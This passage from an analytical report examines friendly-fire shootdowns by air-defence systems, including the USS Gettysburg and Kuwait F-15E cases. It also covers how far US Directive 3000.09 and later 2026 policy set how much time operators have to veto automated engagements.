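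The Tor case is less certain than Iran Air 655. Investigators could compare the Vincennes's recorded data with the crew's reports, but no comparable public record exists for the Tor. The public evidence supports the findings that the display showed a wrong direction and that a person decided to fire. It does not show how carefully the operator examined the rest of the data.

### USS Gettysburg: two missiles at friendly jets

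In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December (22 December on the ship), the cruiser fired SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile reached it, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that the cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

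The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, weak cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

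The ship's systems had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent faults in the IFF equipment and repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored full coverage only shortly before the missile launches. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch wrongly believed that IFF and Link 16 were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed.

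A change of watch made this worse. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who took over did not know about the IFF fault, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, while here the ship's own equipment was faulty, but the operators had much the same problem. They saw no friendly reply and did not know that this could happen with a friendly aircraft.

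The investigation found that sailors across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This doesn't mean the captain had that information in front of him. The investigators also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators criticised people at several levels for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

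Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more detailed version ten months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. By his account, one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar found the aircraft again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise.

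Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation was public, so his details need some caution. The official findings later matched his account of the IFF and Link 16 faults and of the helicopter. The Navy also acknowledged that IFF software problems extended beyond this ship, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Eyer thought the software had made the shootdown inevitable, but the investigators thought people could have prevented it. The investigators' view is more plausible for the second missile, because by then somebody had already radioed, or was about to radio, "Stop shooting at us".

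The strike group could veto the cruiser's engagements. Eyer explains that under what the Navy calls "command by negation", a ship's captain acts on his own authority unless the admiral or the admiral's watch officer stops him. The cruiser launched both missiles at about 11:25 or 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, and investigators found that the watch officer gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report. If that report came before the second launch, the officer had at most about a minute to prevent it. Most of the five minutes passed after both missiles had left the ship. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

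This is some of the best public evidence of how a veto fails in practice. The officer was not aboard the cruiser and received the warning by voice, so he did not have to notice a subtle sign on a display. He still had to work out what the call meant, which ship was firing and whether real missiles were also in the air. If he halted the wrong engagement, the carrier might lose its protection during a raid.

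### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* (2026) reports US Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

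Many people took that to mean a ground battery. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). One of the Journal's sources said that an Iranian drone had just killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait and that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar picked up the F-15Es flying towards them. The Greek news site Zougla said in *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* that the Journal's report relied on three people who knew the early findings, and that Reuters could not verify it.

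Central Command's phrase could cover a fighter on an air-defence patrol, so the two accounts do not necessarily conflict. The command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved while the investigation continued. On 24 September 2026, Valduga (2026) still described the inquiry as unfinished in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses, and outside analysts thought images showed an F/A-18's missile hitting at least one of them.

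The latest official position is therefore that Kuwaiti forces made a mistake, but no inquiry has published the reasons. Nobody has established what the pilot saw on his display, whether he queried the jets by IFF, whether a ground controller told him to fire, or how long he had to decide. If the newspaper's account is right, he fired three separate missiles, so he had at least a moment between shots to reconsider.

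Some commentators drew conclusions before the findings were in. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned the report about the fighter pilot but followed what it called the general consensus, that a Patriot was responsible, and warned about artificial intelligence. Patriot's history makes that guess understandable, but the evidence so far points to a fighter pilot.

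### What a human decision added

The table compares the four cases. Little is known about the Kuwait case, and operators did not always have only seconds to decide.

| Case | What the system indicated | What people decided | Time available | Could they have corrected the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | The captain approved the launch | About 3 min 40 s | Yes, from the ship's own consoles |
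| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong direction | The operator fired without approval | 10 s, according to an Iranian commander | Possibly, from its speed and climb |
| F/A-18s near USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts, then incoming missiles | The captain fired, and the strike group did not stop him | Enough, according to the Navy, which gave no figure | Yes, according to the Navy |
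| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | A fighter pilot reportedly fired three missiles | Not public | Not public |

These cases count against the idea that requiring a person's approval will prevent such accidents. The captain of the Vincennes approved the shot even though he had several minutes, a large staff and a computer that was tracking the airliner correctly. Semi-automatic operation would not have added a safeguard, because he already had to give his consent. The Tor operator was also supposed to get consent from a superior officer, but he fired when he couldn't reach one.

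The Iran Air 655 and Gettysburg cases do not show that the decision should be left to the computer. A rule that used only the recorded climb and civilian code might have spared Iran Air 655, but without a working IFF feed, the same software would have had no better information about the jets near the Gettysburg than the crew had. Eyer says that the cruiser's system will not fire at a target with a valid encrypted reply. This automatic safeguard against human error failed because the replies were not reaching the part of the system that needed them.

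The people who judged the aircraft correctly had information from sources other than the shooters' display. The Sides had its own radar picture and its captain's judgment, and some people on the carrier knew where their aircraft were. In two of the three documented cases, someone within radio range had the correct answer, but it either did not reach the person with the authority to fire or did not persuade him. More seconds would help only if someone used them to get that answer.

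Time pressure still mattered in all three. Fogarty's team thought it had contributed to the distorted reports on the Vincennes, and an operator with ten seconds has no time to get a second opinion. But Rogers had minutes and the airliner was still shot down, so the length of the window alone is a poor guide to whether a crew will catch an error.

### Patriot in Ukraine and the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

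Patriot crews have fought far more since 2023 than they did in the Iraq campaign, but the public knows less about how they operated. Ukraine received its first batteries in April 2023 and has used them against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Two of its reported engagements have led to claims of friendly fire.

On 24 January 2024 a Russian Il-76 transport crashed near Belgorod. Russia said it was carrying 65 Ukrainian prisoners to an exchange, and American officials told the New York Times that a Patriot missile had probably brought it down. Ukraine disputed parts of the Russian account. If prisoners were on board, Ukrainian forces killed their own people, but not because they misidentified the aircraft. It was a Russian military plane, and the battery's crew could not have known from radar who was inside.

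The other claim, which is closer to the events of 2003, concerns Oleksii Mes, a Ukrainian F-16 pilot who died on 26 August 2024 while defending against a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, said that a Patriot had shot him down because units had failed to coordinate. The commander of the air force accused her of trying to discredit it, and no published finding has settled the question. Other possible causes included mechanical failure, pilot error and debris from a drone Mes had destroyed.

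General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the clearest public description of a Patriot crew's time limit after Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, on 23 June 2025. He told reporters that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base and that such a crew has roughly two minutes "to either succeed or fail". He called it the largest single Patriot engagement in American military history. President Trump said that the defenders had shot down 13 of the 14 missiles and that the other posed no threat. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base.

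The crews' task was easier than dividing two minutes by 14 missiles suggests. That gives less than nine seconds each, but it assumes that all the missiles arrived together and one crew had to check them one at a time. More than one battery was firing, Qatari crews took part, and operators can look at several tracks in one glance. Qatar had also closed its airspace beforehand, so there was little civilian traffic to mistake for a missile. A crew in those conditions could reasonably let the computer engage anything it classified as a ballistic missile, though Caine did not say whether the crews did so.

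The fighting over the Gulf in 2026 was more dangerous for friendly pilots, because Iranian aircraft, drones and ballistic missiles came while American jets were flying missions. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that Patriot would face such a mixture. Public accounts of this war and the war in Ukraine do not include which engagement mode crews used, how many engagements each crew fought, or how often a person stopped one. Armies have good reason to keep this secret, since an enemy who knew when a battery needed human approval could time an attack to overload the operator.

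### Why no error rate can be computed

Calculating an error rate requires a count of errors and a count of the occasions when an error could have happened. For air defence, the public count of errors is incomplete, and there is almost no public data on the number of occasions. Those occasions can also be defined in several ways, each producing a rate that measures something different.

The Army calculated that 18 percent of engagements in 2003 were mistaken. The same percentage can't be calculated for later wars. Governments tend to report how many missiles they intercepted and sometimes how many interceptors they bought, but a crew may fire two or more interceptors at one target. Without the number fired per target, nobody can work out from the interceptor count how many times crews decided to fire. Claims of success may also be too high, and armies may not admit that they hit their own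 aircraft.

The mix of targets distorts the ratio too, as it did for 2003. Valduga lists four F-15Es lost in the 2026 campaign, three of them to friendly fire. That 75 percent share mainly reflects how few F-15Es Iran shot down, not how often operators made mistakes. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. Comparing the one jet the Gettysburg destroyed with that number would give a misleading rate of less than half a percent, because the 200 counts enemy attacks rather than the Navy's engagements or the friendly aircraft its ships tracked. Over 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and most of them presumably tracked friendly aircraft every day.

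To judge whether a veto works, one needs to know how many times the computer labelled a friendly aircraft hostile and a person had the chance to object. A pilot's risk per flight does not show this. Suppose that crews in one war saw 100 such labels, stopped 98 of the engagements and shot down two friendly aircraft, while crews in another war saw only two and stopped neither. The veto worked 98 percent of the time in the first war and never in the second, but the public would see two lost aircraft in both.

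Stopped engagements leave the least trace, because a crew that rejects a false missile track causes no wreck and no public inquiry. Batteries can record their engagements electronically, so armies may have figures on how many were stopped, at least where the recorders work. The records would also have to include the mode in use, because a crew that declined to approve an engagement in semi-automatic mode might not have vetoed it in time in automatic mode.

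Even a long record without accidents would set only a loose limit on the rate of friendly fire. If a force has fought n independent engagements with no friendly-fire shootdown, the usual 95 percent upper bound on that rate is about 3/n, which is 1 percent after 300 engagements and 10 percent after 30. Real engagements are not independent, because they come in salvos that the same crew fights with the same software on the same night, so the bound is looser still. Anyone making this calculation for Ukraine's Patriots would also have to decide whether to count the death of Mes as a friendly-fire shootdown.

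## What Directive 3000.09 says about time to intervene

US policy on autonomous weapons began with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), an internal order numbered Directive 3000.09. It was issued nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, so it did not bind the crews in Iraq. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it under the same number. The policy covers a weapon from design to use in combat, whether or not it contains artificial intelligence. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, quoted an official who expected AI to play a growing part in such systems but not to appear in all of them. The policy therefore covers Patriot's older software.

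Neither version of the directive specifies a number of seconds for any step of an engagement, but several clauses affect how much time an operator has or how well they can use it.

### Whose judgment, and when

The central sentence, almost the same in both versions, requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version's glossary defines "appropriate" or "judgment".

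Because the sentence covers commanders as well as operators, the judgment need not come from the person at the console. The sentence also concerns the use of force in general, not each launch. A commander who orders a battery into automatic mode against ballistic missiles has made a judgment about force, perhaps hours before a track appears. If that judgment is enough to satisfy the sentence, compliance hardly depends on how long the operator has to veto a launch.

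A commentary in War on the Rocks defended roughly this view. It argued that the term "loop" wrongly implies constant human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that an accountable person need only authorise force before the weapon goes into action. The argument has some merit, since a person who decides in advance has time to think, but his judgment depends on what he knows at that point. In 2003 crews at Patriot sites were seeing false missile tracks and not telling other sites, so a commander who chose automatic mode may have had little idea of the risk he was accepting.

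Both versions of the directive define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the 2023 version prohibits no type of such weapon. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Neither version contains the word "loop", and the statement is true only in the loose sense that a person always activates the system.

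### How early an operator must be able to stop an engagement

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to setting a deadline in its definition of a weapon with a person on the loop. The department called such a weapon a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" in 2012 and an "operator-supervised" one in 2023, with little other change to the definition. The weapon must be designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

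This wording ties the end of the veto window to an event rather than a set time, and does not specify when the window begins. If a console showed a pending engagement next to a working stop button two seconds before the missile hit, whether the system met the definition would depend on what "ability" to intervene means.

On a narrow reading, the button is enough to satisfy the directive. The phrase "designed to provide" supports this, because it describes the system's design, not what crews manage to do with it. On a practical reading, an operator has the ability to intervene only if he can notice the engagement, recognise that it is wrong and act in time. In the worked example above, noticing a track, reading its data and pressing the button took 13 seconds, so an operator with less time could stop the engagement but would have little basis for doing so.

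The reference to weapon failure favours the practical reading. The 2023 glossary lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, lost communications and unexpected battlefield situations as causes of failure. Software that labels a friendly aircraft as a missile has failed in this sense, and an operator needs time to detect such a failure before he can stop the engagement because of it. But the text does not settle which reading is correct, and nobody has to time an operator before calling a system "operator-supervised".

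The words "unacceptable levels of damage" leave further room for interpretation. They suit a weapon that fires many times, which an operator might stop after the first mistake. By that reading, an officer who stopped USS Gettysburg from firing after its first missile would have intervened early enough, if the Navy could accept the loss of one jet. When a single interceptor is flying at a friendly aircraft, the last chance to intervene is just before the hit. In principle, Patriot's "hold fire" button works until then.

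In 2023 the department added a sentence explaining that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not cutting the risk as far as possible by never firing. This trade-off resembles the earlier calculation for a missed warhead, in which an operator could rationally fire at a target that was probably an aircraft. A battery that followed this policy could still shoot down friendly aircraft from time to time, and the directive gives no way to tell how often would be too often.

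### A time limit on the weapon

One clause mentions time directly. In the 2012 version, a weapon must finish its engagements in a timeframe "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek more input from a person before continuing. The 2023 version also requires the weapon to stay within the intended geographic area and other relevant constraints.

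The clause limits how long the weapon may take to complete an engagement but doesn't guarantee the operator a minimum time to intervene. Such a limit makes most sense for a weapon that searches an area for a long time, because the commander's intended targets may leave and civilians may arrive during the search. A Patriot interceptor reaches its target quickly, so a mistaken shot that hits within a minute satisfies the clause as well as a correct one does.

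This is the only clause that requires the weapon itself to seek human input in the middle of an engagement. The trigger is a breach of the intended limits, and the list of limits doesn't include doubt about what the target is. However, the 2023 reference to "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" is broad, and a commander could arguably use it to cover identity. For example, the commander might specify that the system may engage a supposed ballistic missile only while the track flies at a missile's speed. If the speed didn't match, a battery under that rule would have to stop or get the crew's input, without waiting for someone to open a tab.

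The 2012 version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from starting to select targets by itself when its link to the operator failed. The 2023 version drops that rule, though the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same limit. Neither version has an equivalent rule for a crewed battery that loses contact with its headquarters, as happened to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

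### Displays, training and tests

A clear display lets an operator use more of the time available to intervene. Both versions of the directive require an interface that trained operators can easily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. In 2023 the department suggested making the interface understandable by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. It also added a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the system's technologies and data sources.

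The directive requires feedback on the system's status, but not on the strength of the evidence about a target. A console could meet the requirement without showing how confident the software was in a classification, which data contradicted it, or how many seconds the operator had left to intervene.

The rules on training have a similar gap. The armed services must certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. They must also review training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. The department doesn't specify a number of training hours or require a test of how quickly a trainee can spot an error, so a service that already considers its courses adequate could certify its crews without changing their training.

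Both versions require realistic testing against opponents who adapt. The 2012 version said that these and other measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and the 2023 version lowers this to "sufficient confidence". The lower standard is more realistic, because no set of tests could have guaranteed how Patriot's software would treat every returning aircraft.

Officials could use the directive's testing rules to set how many seconds an operator has to intervene. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, and the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a system that do not use AI. One such requirement might be that nine out of ten trained crews recognise a mislabelled aircraft and stop the engagement in the time available, though the directive does not oblige anyone to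 write it.

The directive's most explicit demand for speed concerns reprogramming. Before the department fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. Fast reprogramming would have been useful in Iraq, where eleven days passed between the two fatal shootdowns, but Patriot would probably not need senior approval and so would not be covered by this requirement.

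### The exemption for the fastest attacks

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before it enters service. Under the directive's 2023 version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

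The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend people against "time-critical or saturation attacks." A time-critical attack presumably leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack involves more targets than a crew could handle one by one, but the directive defines neither term. The department changed several parts of the exemption in 2023.

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
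|---|---|---|
| Supervision | By a "human" operator | By an "operator" |
| Targets | Any, except that the system may not select humans | "Materiel targets" only |
| Defence of bases | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Defence of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board | By weapons on board | By weapons on board, networked weapons, or both |
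| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt, with no condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack |

The change from "humans" to "materiel" probably makes little difference to Patriot. The department takes its definition of materiel from a separate dictionary, but an aircraft is ordinarily military equipment even with a crew inside. An automatic engagement of the Tornado would therefore probably have counted as an attack on a materiel target, although the shootdown killed two people.

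The networking change matters more. A weapon can now qualify while defending a base some distance away, using information from other sensors. This can give an operator a wider view of the airspace, but it can also put him further from the people who know which aircraft are friendly and make him depend on a track he cannot check himself.

The last row is not limited to emergencies, so a supervised weapon defending a deployed drone boat can qualify even if its operator has several minutes to consider each target. The department does not explain why a threat to an uncrewed vessel should need less scrutiny than a slow attack on a crewed one.

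The directive doesn't explain the main exemption either, but the reasons are easy to guess. A review in Washington doesn't give operators more time in battle, and a base under missile attack may have no better option than an automatic defence. The operators are also usually among those who will die if the defence fails. The exemption leaves the general duties in place, including those on judgment, displays, training, testing and legal review.

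The exemption removes checks that apply to slower weapons. For those weapons, senior officials must verify that the combination of design and planned use "accounts for risks to non-targets". No other clause mentions non-targets by name, and in Iraq the non-targets that mattered were friendly aircraft. Before fielding, the officials must also verify that displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. For an exempt weapon, the armed service that wants it must satisfy itself on the same points.

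The exemption from outside review is hard to defend given the evidence about short intervention windows. An operator with several minutes can make up for a poor display or incomplete training by asking someone else, but one with twenty seconds depends almost entirely on what designers, testers and instructors did beforehand. Outside review of that earlier work would therefore be most valuable for the weapons the exemption covers.

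Read strictly, the exemption does have a lower limit on the time to intervene. It covers only operator-supervised weapons, which by definition an operator must be able to stop before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon too fast for any operator to prevent that damage is not operator-supervised and needs senior approval. The strength of this limit again depends on whether "ability" means only having a stop button or having a realistic chance of using it well.

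The 2023 version added the safeguard that Department rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, ideally before formal development and again before fielding. A working group can advise on doubtful cases if a service or agency asks. The directive does not specify what evidence the record should contain, so it might include results from timed trials with operators or only a sentence about the weapon's purpose.

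### A 2003 Patriot battery under the directive

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery is a semi-autonomous weapon because it fires only at targets that a person has selected. The computer may find, identify and rank targets and decide when to launch, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. In automatic mode, the battery is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

In the setting that Hawley calls tactical ballistic missile automatic mode, a battery may fire by itself at anything it classifies as a ballistic missile. Under the 2023 glossary, the battery is autonomous for those tracks, even though commanders have chosen in advance to engage ballistic missiles. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class of targets does not count as a group.

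Under the 2023 version, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approval as any other autonomous weapon. Patriot would therefore need review, even though its crews usually work in semi-automatic mode, unless it qualified for the local-defence exemption. The table applies the main requirements to the batteries as they operated in 2003, as far as the public record allows.

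| Requirement in the 2023 version | Semi-automatic mode, probably used against the Tornado | Automatic mode, possibly used against the F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage | Not part of the definition | Met on paper by "hold fire", doubtful in practice |
| Engagement keeps to the intended time | Met | Doubtful, if the missiles launched before anyone meant to fire |
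| Trained operators can understand the display | Doubtful | Not met, if an order to ready the launchers also fired them |
| Relevant personnel can explain the data sources | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Realistic tests give sufficient confidence | Doubtful, since tests had revealed false classifications | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy | Not met | Not met |

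Only the definition of a supervised autonomous system requires that an operator be able to stop the weapon in time. If the crew consented to the shot that killed the Tornado's airmen, the battery was acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. The definition of that category requires no means of stopping a missile after launch, though Patriot had one. A stricter rule on veto windows would not have addressed the error, which lay in the consent.

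The 2023 clause on data sources might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. If they had been able to explain how the computer reached its label, they would have known that the missing IFF reply was not independent evidence. However, the clause does not require every operator to have this knowledge, because it refers to "relevant personnel", which a service could take to mean its engineers.

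The battery's engagement of the F/A-18 was semi-autonomous if the command post ordered the launch, but autonomous if the director meant only to ready the launchers, as Hawley thinks. In the second case, the clause on time would be relevant, because the engagement would have begun before the director wanted one and so would hardly have been within his intended timeframe. The 2023 wording on displays applies even more closely to this error, since he needed to know which action the system would take next.

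The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and operator training. No public evidence shows that anyone had tested keeping launchers on standby in automatic mode, or trained crews to do it. The requirement might have discouraged this improvised practice, but banning the practice without a replacement could have left the batteries fully automatic.

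The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would fairly clearly have qualified for the exemption, because it was protecting troops at Camp Doha. Echo Battery's case is less certain, because a temporary field position may not count as an "installation". The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so the absence of an incoming missile would not have removed it.

If the exemption did apply, the Army would have been the main judge of its own compliance. Under the directive, false classifications found in testing would not have automatically kept Patriot out of service. The services must arrange monitoring to detect changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. That might have caught the false tracks in Kuwait and Jordan, but only if the Army had collected the reports and someone had acted on them within days. Specifying a number of seconds for intervention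 would have helped with neither problem, and the existing clauses would have helped only if officials had applied them firmly to a weapon that the Army already considered a success.

### Changes under way in 2026

The US military has a separate joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. Officials approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it and described it in a report that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

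A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It anticipates a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from consent to veto. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would leave less time for a veto unless detection also came earlier.

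The same doctrine contains warnings relevant to the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. It says commanders must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says automation is no substitute for "human thinking or proactive communications". According to Bloomberg, the doctrine notes the need for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Its chapter on the future is a forecast, and Directive 3000.09 already allows the kind of system that chapter describes, subject to review or an exemption.

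Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This could be consistent with Patriot's automatic mode, because the department may not regard Patriot's software as AI. Such assurances about AI can therefore leave out older automated weapons.

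On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The department must also review the directive every year from then on.

The memorandum gives little indication of what should change. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit four broad policies on adopting, adapting, assuring and accounting for AI. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or order the department to keep or drop that standard. AI systems must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. Like the definition of a supervised weapon, this requires a means of intervening but sets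 no time for it. It is slightly weaker than that definition, because corrective action could come after the damage.

No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as a future step on 24 July. Vincent (2026) did not mention a revised directive in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, her 2 December article on the Pentagon's plans for a new headquarters for drones and robots. The department could have met the deadline without publishing the new version, but the 2023 version is the latest available for comparison.

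Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft-identification survey, told NOTUS that the department had drafted the current text to adapt to new technology. That may be one reason the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to intervene. A minimum long enough for a drone that flies for hours would make defence against a ballistic missile impossible, and one that suited missile defence would be far too short for the drone. This would be less of a problem if the directive required each weapon's designers to state and test their own minimum.

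Others want the update to cover more of the process that leads to a shot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* treats the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or missile that delivers the force. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so if an operator's track comes from a separate network, an error in that network may fall outside the rules even though it uses up his time to decide. Patriot's battalion computer is probably part of the weapon, but future networks that join many sensors and launchers may be harder to divide into weapon and non-weapon parts.

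The department is also shortening the reviews that exempt weapons still face. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September asking for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules for operating these weapons. Weapons that fire automatically at incoming drones would often qualify for the directive's exemption, so the faster reviews may be most of the scrutiny they still receive.

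Even existing guidance does not always reach the teams that build the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Still, monitoring after deployment might have helped the Army learn about Patriot's false tracks sooner.

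Congress may put parts of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. It would keep the "appropriate levels" standard, which Liang says has lacked a clear definition, and would write the senior review into law. Weapons would need supervision by human operators, a method for intervening or ending an engagement, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. Liang mentions no minimum time for operators to intervene. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

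The Senate committee also wants a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For air defence, the record would be most useful if near misses included every time a crew stopped the system from engaging a friendly aircraft.

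## Whether a veto of a few seconds can count as human judgment

Directive 3000.09 leaves open whether the human judgment it requires can come from a commander's earlier decisions or must come from someone looking at the particular target. Governments, campaigners and scholars have argued over this since 2014 at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

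### Judgment exercised before the battle

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Human Rights Watch, in its review of the 2023 directive, notes that American delegates repeatedly objected to "control" at the UN talks and that the Pentagon deleted the word from several passages of the directive. A Pentagon official explained at a briefing that people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from judgment. The choice matters for a short veto because control suggests someone who can stop the weapon as it acts, while a commander can exercise judgment hours earlier.

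The best argument for counting those earlier decisions as human judgment is that people have time to think when they make them. Before a battery goes on duty, people choose its mode, its area, the types of target and the rules of engagement, and they can consult intelligence and the airspace plan. The veto is then one safeguard among several. The defence of Al Udeid in 2025 fits this argument well, because Qatar had already closed its airspace and much less depended on what a crew could check in two minutes.

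The 2003 cases complicate the argument that human judgment can be exercised before the final seconds, because many of the mistakes were earlier decisions, such as the broad classification criteria and the choice to put a battery on duty without its data links. If such decisions count as the human judgment, officials need to examine them as closely as critics want to examine the final seconds.

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. In 2023 an official declined to say whether that had changed.

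### Control at the moment of attack

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced that phrase in 2013, and it has become the main rival to the American standard, which calls for an "appropriate level" of human judgment. In *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic asked what level was appropriate and whether, for instance, one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch found that the Pentagon had still not defined the level or said who decides it.

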